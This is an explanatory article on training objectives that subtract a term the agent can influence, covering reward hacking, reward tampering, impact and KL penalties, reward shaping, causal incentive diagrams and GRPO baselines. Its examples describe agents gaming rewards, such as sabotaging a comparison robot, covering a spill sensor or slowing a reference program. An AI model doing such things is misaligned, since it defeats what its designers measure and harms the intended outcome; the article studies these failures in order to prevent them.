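# Objectives that subtract a quantity the agent itself can push down

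## What does it mean to subtract something the agent can change?

In machine learning, an objective is the number a system is trained to raise. Many objectives are differences, such as a program's result minus an earlier version's result, a robot's reward minus a penalty for the damage it does, or a player's score minus the opponent's. A system can raise a difference by raising the first quantity or by lowering the second, and both count equally. Designers usually have a good reason to subtract the second quantity, and they often treat it as fixed. If the system's own behaviour can lower that quantity, training may produce a system that scores better while doing its job worse.

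### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of these objectives belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or the machine it controls, is called the agent. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. Training changes the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely.

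*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F, and the two actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds the policy settles on something like "heater on below 70, off otherwise", without anyone having programmed that rule. A policy's overall score, J, is the total reward it collects over a run, averaged over chance events. In many setups, later rewards count for less than early ones.

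The scheme also applies to language models. The prompt is the state, a complete answer is the action, and the policy is the model, or more exactly its weights, the numbers that determine how likely each answer is. The reward often comes from a second network, called a reward model, that developers train on people's judgements to predict which answers people will like. Lambert points out that this kind of training starts from a model that can already write, whereas the thermostat started from nothing.

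A reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, so an agent can raise its score while doing worse at what the designer wanted. This is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent ended up circling in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

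Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair consisting of a proxy reward, which training uses, and a true reward, which the designer cares about, is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, who asks only for a clean attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

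Few pairs of rewards are unhackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that randomize between actions, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Calling an objective hackable therefore establishes that a bad trade exists among the possible policies, but not whether training will find it.

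### The form J = G − λB

The objectives at issue here share one shape:

J(π) = G(π) − λB(π)

Here π is the policy, G is the quantity the designer wants the agent to raise, and B is the subtracted term. The positive weight λ sets how many units of G one unit of B is worth. The problem arises because B depends on π. If B were the same whatever the agent did, subtracting it would lower every policy's score by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

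Suppose a warehouse scores a sorting robot by the parcels it sorts each minute minus the parcels sorted by the robot at the next belt, with λ = 1. Working honestly, the robot sorts 10 parcels and its neighbour sorts 6. If the robot instead spends part of its time pushing loose packaging onto the neighbour's belt, it sorts 8 parcels and the neighbour sorts 1.

| Policy | Own parcels (G) | Neighbour's parcels (B) | Score (J = G − B) | Parcels sorted in all |
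|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Sabotage | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Sabotage reduces the robot's own count by 2 parcels and the subtracted count by 5, so the robot's score rises by 3. The agent therefore prefers the worse result, in which the warehouse's total falls by 7 parcels. If the neighbour's count had been fixed at 6, sabotage would have scored 2 and honest work 4. The weight on the subtracted term also matters. With λ = 0.1, honest work scores 9.4 and sabotage 7.9. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, G − B and G form a hackable pair, because switching from honest work to sabotage raises G − B from 4 to 7 but lowers G from 10 to 8.

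The agent can learn to do this without a plan or ill will. If some packaging lands on the neighbour's belt by accident and a higher score follows, training makes the movement that put it there more likely.

It also doesn't require interfering with the scoring. In reward tampering, an agent alters the process that produces its reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this to a person hacking into their employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary. The sorting robot is more like a salesman whose bonus depends on outselling a colleague, and who hides the colleague's phone. Payroll then computes the bonus correctly from true sales figures. Checking that the scoring code is intact would therefore detect reward tampering but not the robot's behavior.

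How far an agent can push B down depends on what it can affect. A language model that only answers questions can affect little beyond its own text, although in some objectives the subtracted term depends on that text. Models that run code, edit files and run tests can affect more, possibly including the program they are measured against. Reward hacking is already a familiar problem with such models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task.

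### Comparison baselines and penalties

Whether a fall in B is a problem depends on why the designer subtracted it. In the warehouse, the neighbour's count is a comparison baseline, a subtracted term that the robot's own count is measured against. The number of parcels a robot sorts depends on its skill and on things it can't control, such as how many parcels arrive that morning. A busy morning raises both robots' counts, and the subtraction cancels much of the effect. If the robot pushes its neighbour's count down, it looks better by comparison but achieves nothing that anyone wanted.

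A penalty is a subtracted term that stands for some harm H, and here the designer does want the agent to lower it. For example, the numbers from the sabotage case could instead describe a robot that mops floors. G is the number of rooms it cleans, and B is the number of litres of water it spills, as recorded by a sensor in the floor. Working fast, it cleans 10 rooms and spills 6 litres, which scores 4. Working carefully, it cleans 8 rooms and spills 1 litre, which scores 7. Careful work gets the higher score, as sabotage did, but this time the designer agrees with the ranking, because the penalty is meant to make the robot clean two fewer rooms in order to spill five fewer litres.

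The penalty fails when B falls but H does not. For example, the robot could also park its bucket on top of the sensor and then work fast.

| Policy | Rooms (G) | Recorded spill (B) | Real spill (H) | Score (G − B) | What the designer wanted (G − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Fast, sensor covered | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Covering the sensor scores highest of the three and is the worst for the designer. Skalse and colleagues count tampering with sensors as reward tampering, which they treat as a special case of reward hacking. A penalty can also fail when the measurements are accurate. For example, they mention universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. If a rating penalizes a university for admitting a large share of its applicants, it is using that share as a proxy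 for low standards. The admissions office can reduce the share by rejecting good students, which makes the entering class weaker.

The two uses need different repairs. Setting B in advance, so that the agent can't change it, is a sound way to protect a yardstick. But it would make a penalty useless, because a robot that gets the same penalty however much water it spills has no reason to spill less. A penalty needs a B that keeps tracking H even when training rewards the agent for lowering B.

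The formula doesn't show which use the designer has in mind. A chess program can reasonably maximise its own score minus the other player's score, because weakening the opponent's position is part of playing chess. In the warehouse, the same formula rewards vandalism. Whether a fall in B is a success or a hack depends on what the designer wanted, so someone has to state that separately.

### The same form in other clothes

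Some objectives, such as regret, contain a subtraction that is easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the regret of a policy as V* − V, where V* is the expected return of the best policy and V is the policy's own expected return. Minimising regret is the same as maximising V − V*, so G is V, B is V*, and λ is 1. In a fixed environment V* is a constant, so minimising regret is equivalent to maximising reward. The two objectives differ only if the agent's behaviour can change what the best alternative would have earned.

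Ratios hide a subtraction too. Developers often score a program that is supposed to make some computation faster by its speed-up, its own speed divided by the speed of a reference program. Taking logarithms gives

log(speed-up) = log(own speed) − log(reference speed)

In any single comparison, raising the ratio also raises this difference, and vice versa, because a logarithm increases with the number inside it. Averaged over many tasks, the two can rank programs differently, because the logarithm reduces the influence of very large ratios. If the reference takes 12 seconds and the new program takes 6, the speed-up is 2. Slowing the reference to 24 seconds raises the speed-up to 4 without any change to the new program.

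A hard limit on B also leads to an objective that subtracts B. A standard way to maximise G while keeping B under a ceiling c is to maximise G − λ(B − c), adjusting λ until the ceiling holds. For any given λ, λc is constant, so this is equivalent to maximising G − λB.

### The families of objective

Policy-gradient methods change a model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely, but they work from noisy samples. Murphy explains that subtracting the average reward expected in the same situation from the reward received reduces this noise. The difference is the action's advantage. The average serves as a baseline for comparison, and it depends on the agent's own policy.

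Improvement rewards score a model by how much better a later answer is than an earlier one. The earlier answer is the baseline, and often the same model wrote it.

Relative scores measure an agent against something outside it, such as a rival's score or the speed of a reference program. The sorting robot is scored this way.

Impact penalties lower an agent's score for changing the world, or for changing what it could achieve in it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the general form as U = u − μR, where u is an active goal such as curing cancer or filtering spam, R measures impact and μ is the weight. It also caps u, so that a huge gain on the goal cannot outweigh a huge impact. A later version, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes it as the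 reward minus λ times a rescaled penalty. Any such penalty must measure change from some comparison state. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) considers three: the starting state, the state the world would be in had the agent never acted (the inaction baseline), and a stepwise version, updated at each step, of what would follow if the agent now did nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tests the same three with a penalty based on which states remain reachable.

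KL penalties are common in the training of language models. The objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen earlier version of the same model, with β in place of λ. To compute the KL divergence, take the log of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and average over the policy's own outputs. An answer that the policy gives twice as often as the reference model does counts as log 2, about 0.69, in that average. The divergence stands for the harm of drift, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for penalizing it, which is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

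Regret objectives use the best alternative as their baseline. Designers seldom have the best possible policy, so they use substitutes. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method for generating training environments. In PAIRED, one learner designs game levels and earns one player's score minus a second player's, which estimates the second player's regret.

Adversarial losses train two models against each other, penalizing one when the other, the adversary, succeeds. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces synthetic data, such as images, and the adversary tries to tell this data from real data. The adversary's success rate acts as a penalty on the first model, standing in for the remaining difference between the synthetic and real data.

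## When does lowering the subtracted term pay?

### The exploitation condition

Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another. Let g be the amount by which the switch lowers G, and b the amount by which it lowers B, with a negative number standing for a rise. The score J = G − λB then changes by λb − g, so the switch pays exactly when

λb > g

For the sorting robot, sabotage lowers its own count by 2 parcels and its neighbour's by 5. Sabotage therefore raises the robot's score whenever λ is greater than 2/5, which is why it scored higher than honest work at λ = 1 and lower at λ = 0.1. A small λ is only a partial remedy, because the warehouse subtracts the neighbour's count to cancel the effect of busy mornings, and a small λ cancels little of that effect.

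A higher score is a failure only if the designer loses by it. Write the designer's own value as U = G − λH, where H is the harm that B is supposed to measure, and let h be the fall in H. The switch lowers U when λh < g. It raises the score and lowers the designer's value at the same time when

λh < g < λb

This is the exploitation condition. It can hold only if b is greater than h, that is, if the subtracted term falls by more than the harm does. The mopping robot from the previous section, with λ = 1, offers one switch that the designer wants and two that exploit the penalty:

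| Switch | Fall in rooms (g) | Fall in recorded spill (b) | Fall in real spill (h) | Change in J | Change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast to careful | 2 | 5 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Fast to fast with sensor covered | 1 | 6 | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| Careful to fast with sensor covered | −1 | 1 | −5 | +2 | −4 |

In the last row the robot gives up nothing, because it cleans one room more than it did when it worked carefully.

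A comparison baseline doesn't measure a harm, so h is 0 and the condition becomes 0 < g < λb. The agent gives up some real output and gains more than that from the comparison. If the designer also values what the baseline counts, lowering it is itself harmful. The warehouse wants the neighbour's parcels sorted too, so h is −5 for sabotage, and sabotage would meet the condition even if the robot sorted no fewer parcels itself.

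Skalse and colleagues call J and U a hackable pair if at least one switch between available policies meets the condition. Their theorem that few pairs are unhackable relies on a policy's total reward being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If B and H are both totals of this kind and the agent can randomize freely, a penalty that is merely close to the harm nearly always leaves some exploitative switch. The theorem also holds for policies that score near the maximum, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

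A designer can avoid this problem by limiting the list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list containing at least two different behaviours, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a list of just two, the best policy under its repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable between them. The theorem assumes a fixed reward for each action in each state, so it doesn't cover a B computed from the policy's own probabilities, such as a KL penalty on a language model.

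Skalse and colleagues say their test is arguably too strict, since training may never come across the bad switch. They cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who hand-wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot affect

The safest subtracted term is one that no choice of the agent changes. Suppose B equals the same number c for every available policy. Then for any two policies π and π′,

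J(π) − J(π′) = (G(π) − λc) − (G(π′) − λc) = G(π) − G(π′)

The constant cancels, so J ranks the policies as G does, whatever λ and c are. B may still vary by chance, since J averages over chance events and only the average of B has to stay the same. It may also vary with circumstances outside the agent's control, such as the number of parcels that arrive. If the average of B depends on the policy, J may rank the policies differently from G. Whenever one policy has both a higher G and a higher average B than another, a large enough λ reverses their order.

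Economists meet the same requirement when they design payments that make people report their preferences truthfully. In a Groves mechanism, an organiser asks everyone how much each possible outcome is worth to them and picks the outcome with the highest reported total. The organiser then pays each person the sum of what the others reported for that outcome, minus a charge k. A person ends up with

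own value + others' reported values − k

Each person's charge may depend on the other people's reports but not on that person's own. A person's report can then affect their result only by changing the outcome. They do best under the outcome that maximises their true value plus the values the others report. The organiser picks that outcome if the person reports truthfully, so honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report.

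In lecture notes for a University of Toronto course, Shah uses the example of giving one Xbox to one of several friends. With no charge, the giver would have to pay each friend who doesn't get it the amount that the friend who does get it thinks it's worth. Edward Clarke's rule avoids this expense by setting k to the highest total value the others could have had if the person weren't there. Each person then pays for the loss their presence causes the others. If three friends value the console at $100, $70 and $40, the first gets it and pays $70, and the other two pay nothing.

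Now suppose the giver sets k to the highest report, including the person's own. The first friend would pay $100 after an honest report but only $71 after reporting $71, and would still get the console. The friend gains $29 just by lowering the subtracted term, and the giver no longer learns what the console is worth to the winner.

Wolpert and Tumer studied a related problem in groups of learning agents in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). If every agent's reward is the whole group's score, no agent can gain at the group's expense, but in a large group each agent can hardly distinguish its own effect from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer instead reward each agent with the group's score minus a term that doesn't depend on that agent's own move. Because the agent can't change the subtracted term, any change of move that raises its reward also raises the group's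 score. They call rewards with this property factored. Rewards of this type are usually called difference rewards.

One version, the Wonderful Life Utility, subtracts the score the group would have had if the agent had made some fixed move, such as doing nothing. In the warehouse, suppose the neighbour sorts 6 parcels whenever the robot stands still. The robot then gets 16 − 6 = 10 for honest work and 9 − 6 = 3 for sabotage, so it no longer has an incentive to sabotage. In earlier work, Wolpert and Tumer tried this reward on a puzzle in which players choose which night to visit a bar that is boring when empty and unpleasant when crowded. It could do better by orders of magnitude than giving every player the group score as a reward.

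A second version, which Wolpert and Tumer call the Aristocrat Utility, subtracts the average score over all the moves the agent might have made, weighted by how likely it is to make each one. This baseline doesn't depend on the move the agent actually makes, but it does depend on the agent's policy. As the agent learns from the reward, the probabilities of its moves change, and the baseline computed from the old probabilities is out of date. Wolpert and Tumer found it easier in practice to use a fixed move, ideally one close to the agent's average behaviour.

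Wolpert and Lawson, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, state that a difference reward is factored, meaning it ranks an agent's moves correctly, if and only if the subtracted term is independent of the agent's actions. But in their simulations with groups of 50 agents, some rewards that weren't exactly aligned with the group's score consistently did better than factored ones, because they gave each agent a much clearer signal. This is a reason not to insist on independence in every case, since an agent also has to be able to learn from its reward.

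### Rewards for progress

A reward for progress subtracts the agent's previous position from its current one. The agent controls both, so it can lower the subtracted term by moving backwards. One kind of progress reward is still safe, because its subtractions cancel over a whole run.

Designers add such rewards when the real reward comes too late to guide learning, for instance only when a robot reaches its goal. The practice is known as reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents the central result, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

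F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a run of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to the last potential minus the first. An agent that goes from potential 0 to 1, back to 0 and again to 1 earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as if it had gone to 1 once and stopped. Going up and back down still earns nothing when the discount factor γ is below 1, because the step up earns γ and the step down subtracts 1 one step later, which is discounted to γ.

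Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping lowers the expected total from a state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so the policies' ranking can't change. Shaping therefore preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to work by Porteus in 1975. They also describe a partial converse by Ng, Harada and Russell, which says that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, under an assumption about the environment's dynamics.

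The guarantee depends on the potential at the start and end of the run. If training cuts a run short while the potential is high, Φ(s_T) stays in the total, so the agent has an incentive to end the run in a high-potential state. For undiscounted problems, the theorem therefore requires a final state with potential 0. The agent must also be unable to choose its starting state. A model that earns a bonus for improving on its own first answer fails this condition because it chooses that answer.

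If an objective rewards progress but doesn't penalize setbacks, gains and losses no longer cancel. An agent that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and again to 1 then earns 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and each further lap adds 1, so the total can grow without limit. Discounting makes the total finite, but it can still be large. With γ = 0.99, an endless loop earns about 50 times as much as a single step from 0 to 1.

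Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and wins 100 at its goal. If each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. Riding back and forth then gains 1 point per lap, which eventually adds up to more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step back loses 4 points, so a lap loses 2, as it did before shaping.

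This failure has occurred in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Riding away from the goal on one half of each circle let it earn more reward by riding towards the goal on the other half. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function had encouraged this.

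### Four routes to the subtracted term

An agent can affect B in four ways, and blocking one may not block the others. The sorting robot does it through an action in the same episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. It pushes packaging onto the next belt, which lowers the neighbour's count before the comparison.

In the bicycle example, riding away from the goal earns the agent no reward at that moment, but it changes the position from which its next progress is measured. The agent can learn to do this only if training credits an action with rewards that arrive later.

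If the program computes B from the same weights that training adjusts, an update can lower B by changing those weights, without any action in the world. For example, a model's reward might be the quality of its answer minus its own prediction of that quality. An update that makes the prediction more pessimistic then raises the reward without changing the answer.

The last way an agent can lower the subtracted term is by interfering with its measurement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between changing the program that computes the reward and corrupting the information that program receives. The mopping robot does the second when it parks its bucket on the floor sensor.

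Programmers often protect a subtracted term with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat B as a constant when the weights are updated. To see what this does, write θ for the weights and π(a) for the probability of action a, and let B depend on both a and θ. The gradient of J, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

∇J = E[(G − λB) ∇log π(a)] − λ E[∇B]

Here E is the average over the policy's own actions, and ∇B is the gradient of B with respect to the weights, with the action held fixed. The first term makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the second lowers B directly through the weights. A stop-gradient removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

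It therefore blocks the direct push along the shared-weights route but leaves the other three routes open. For the sorting robot, the second term was already zero, because the neighbour's parcel count isn't computed from the robot's weights. The first term still contains a B of 6 after honest work and a B of 1 after sabotage, so training still reinforces sabotage. It also still reinforces riding in circles and covering the sensor, because in each case lowering B raises the agent's score.

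Even on the shared-weights route, a stop-gradient protects only the gradient. B still changes as the weights are updated, and any process that selects models by their scores can favour those with a low B. A stop-gradient can also do damage when the subtracted term is a penalty. If the penalty depends only on the weights, it is the same for every action and favours none of them, so deleting the second term removes the whole incentive to reduce the harm.

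### Causal influence diagrams

Finding the routes in a complicated system requires a map of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it maximises and a circle for anything else. An arrow from one to another means the first may affect the second.

The diagrams show where an agent could have an instrumental control incentive, which is a reason to influence something as a means to reward. To define this incentive, suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects a variable X separately from how it affects everything else. If that choice would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain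 of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) arrives at the same graphical test for a formal definition of what an agent intends.

For an objective of the form G − λB, the diagram always has an arrow from B to the score because B is in the formula, so the test is whether any chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision to B. If none does, the agent has no incentive to control B, which agrees with the proof that a term the agent doesn't affect leaves the ranking unchanged.

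Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts influence a user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system could gain by making its users more emotional and thus more predictable. The researchers suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

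A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain, an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and there may be no actual dependence. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. The sorting robot has the same diagram at λ = 0.1 and at λ = 1, though sabotage raises its total score only at the larger weight. The results also depend on including the right arrows, so a designer who never thought of the bucket and the sensor would draw a diagram that looks safe.

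### Path-specific objectives

When an unwanted chain of arrows exists, the designer can leave it in the world and exclude its effects from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate state", their term for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. A path-specific objective scores an action only by its effects along approved paths. In place of the delicate state's actual value, it uses the value the state would have had under some default action. That value must not depend on what the agent does, or the incentive to manipulate the state would return.

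For the sorting robot, the method treats the neighbour's count as delicate and uses 6 in its place, the number of parcels the neighbour sorts when left alone. The robot then scores higher by working honestly than by sabotaging the neighbour.

A penalty needs a finer distinction, because the designer wants the agent to reduce the harm but not to interfere with the measurement. For the mopping robot, the delicate state is the condition of the sensor. The objective should subtract the spill that an uncovered sensor would have recorded given what the robot actually did. Working fast with the sensor covered then scores 9 − 6 = 3, which is less than the 7 for careful work. This requires someone to be able to work out what the uncovered sensor would have recorded.

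Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a small grid world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective computes its rewards as if the person were still on the path, and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short way. With the agent acting at random a tenth of the time, such accidents raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

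In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They trained a population of recommenders by gradient descent to predict users' clicks, and every ten steps they replaced the worst performers with the best. This selection led the recommenders to steer users towards more predictable tastes. The researchers then changed the selection to judge each recommender as if its users' preferences had evolved without its influence. Preferences drifted less, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random.

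That leftover drift shows that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom harm it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe the trade-off with impact penalties in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. An impact penalty would give a recommender a reason to stop its users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective avoids this, but it also gives the recommender no reason to avoid creating an echo chamber.

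The inserted values are also hard to obtain. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the effects the method needs. Designers can compute these effects in a simulation or estimate them under further assumptions. Designers also have to draw the right diagram, observe at least part of the delicate state, and decide which parts of the world count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

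## Do policy-gradient baselines invite a model to lower them?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from each answer's reward an estimate of the average reward the model earns on the same prompt. The model could lower that average by answering badly, but training gives it no incentive to do so, because the subtraction makes the weight updates less noisy without changing their average. Some common shortcuts weaken this guarantee, and it doesn't apply if the difference itself becomes the reward.

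### Why training subtracts a baseline

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The model samples an answer y and receives a reward r, and the training program moves the weights in the direction

r ∇log π(y)

where π(y) is the answer's probability and ∇log π(y) is the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. Averaged over the model's answers, this is the gradient of the expected reward. A single sample can be far from the average, however.

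Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that "yes" earns 11 and "no" earns 10. A single weight controls the choice, and ∇log π is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". The update is 5.5 after a "yes" and −5 after a "no". The average, 0.25, correctly favours "yes", but half of the updates go the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward makes the update 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after a "yes" and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 after a "no", which removes the noise without changing the average.

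This works for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second step uses the fact that π ∇log π equals ∇π, and the third that probabilities always add up to 1. As Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, b may be random and may depend on the prompt or on other sampled answers, as long as it is independent of y given the prompt.

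Policy-gradient methods put a stop-gradient on the baseline b, so updates don't lower it directly through the weights. The model is therefore trained to raise the reward r, not r − b. Without the stop-gradient, if b exactly equaled the expected reward, the push to lower b would cancel the push to raise r, and the model would learn nothing.

### A group of four answers

Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't need a critic. The model answers each prompt several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's first model trained this way used groups of 64 answers. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published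 training methods, gives 16 for DeepSeek's later model R1.

Suppose a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5. If the first answer had been wrong, the mean would have been 0.25.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward if answer 1 is spoiled | Advantage if answer 1 is spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
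| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |

Spoiling answer 1 raises the advantages of the other three answers by 0.25 each. But each advantage only weights the update for its own answer, so training doesn't credit answer 1 with those gains and makes it less likely. The sorting robot's case differed because the action that lowered its neighbour's count was also credited with the higher score. The increased advantages of answers 2, 3 and 4 have no effect on average, because the model sampled those answers independently of answer 1.

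Zhou and colleagues rewrite the update in a form that contains no baseline at all. Up to a constant factor, it is the average over all pairs of answers of

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇log π(yᵢ) − ∇log π(yⱼ))

Each pair with different rewards pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, and pairs with equal rewards have no effect. Answer 1 wins two comparisons and ties one in the original group, but loses one and ties two once it is spoiled.

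*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. The model computes each answer's probability from a score, and an answer's effect on its own score is proportional to its probability times its advantage. A below-average answer therefore generally loses probability. It can still gain if the model represents it much like a better answer, because an update that favours one then also favours the other.

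### When the group mean includes the answer's own reward

GRPO's baseline isn't quite independent of the answer, because the group mean includes the answer's own reward. In a group of G answers, the other rewards in the baseline don't change the average update, but the answer's own reward r adds r/G to the baseline. The average update is therefore 1 − 1/G times the true gradient, or three quarters of it in a group of four.

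Failing still lowers an answer's advantage, because when its reward falls by 1, its baseline falls by only 1/G. Multiplying every advantage by G/(G − 1) undoes the shrinkage caused by including an answer in its own baseline. This is equivalent to comparing each answer with the mean of the others, which is called a leave-one-out baseline. In the example, answer 1 then gets an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which is 4/3 of the original 0.5. Han and Hu consider the two baselines practically equivalent, since a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the shrinkage.

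The difference can matter when group sizes vary. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors over up to three turns. Some attempts end early or become invalid, so later turns can have smaller groups. With 16 answers the factor is about 0.94, but with two it is 0.5. In their comparison, the leave-one-out version produced more programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference at every turn, while the GRPO version stopped improving after about 200 steps. Liu and colleagues also argue that leaving an answer out of its own baseline gives rare successes a stronger signal, but within a group it strengthens every advantage by the same factor, so it doesn't favour successes over failures.

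Even with the right scale, a group mean is only an estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that the extra error, compared with knowing the true expected reward, shrinks with the square of the group size. Larger groups mean fewer prompts on the same budget, so the best size balances the two. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for that size. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the group mean is close to the best possible baseline, but they assume that an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its gradient. Han and Hu dispute this assumption for language models, because longer answers have larger gradients and length often correlates with reward.

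### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. In a group of 16, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1 if half the answers are correct, but 3.87 if it is the only correct one. Dividing therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

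Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximises. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht (2025) that GRPO optimises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward. If answers either pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, dividing by the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) turns the gradient of p into the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. This function rises with p, so failing more often on a prompt never raises the score for that prompt. But the total score across prompts can rise while the average success rate falls. For example, a model that solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 90 percent scores 4.07 in total. At 40 and 98 percent it scores 4.23, though its average success rate drops from 70 to 69 percent.

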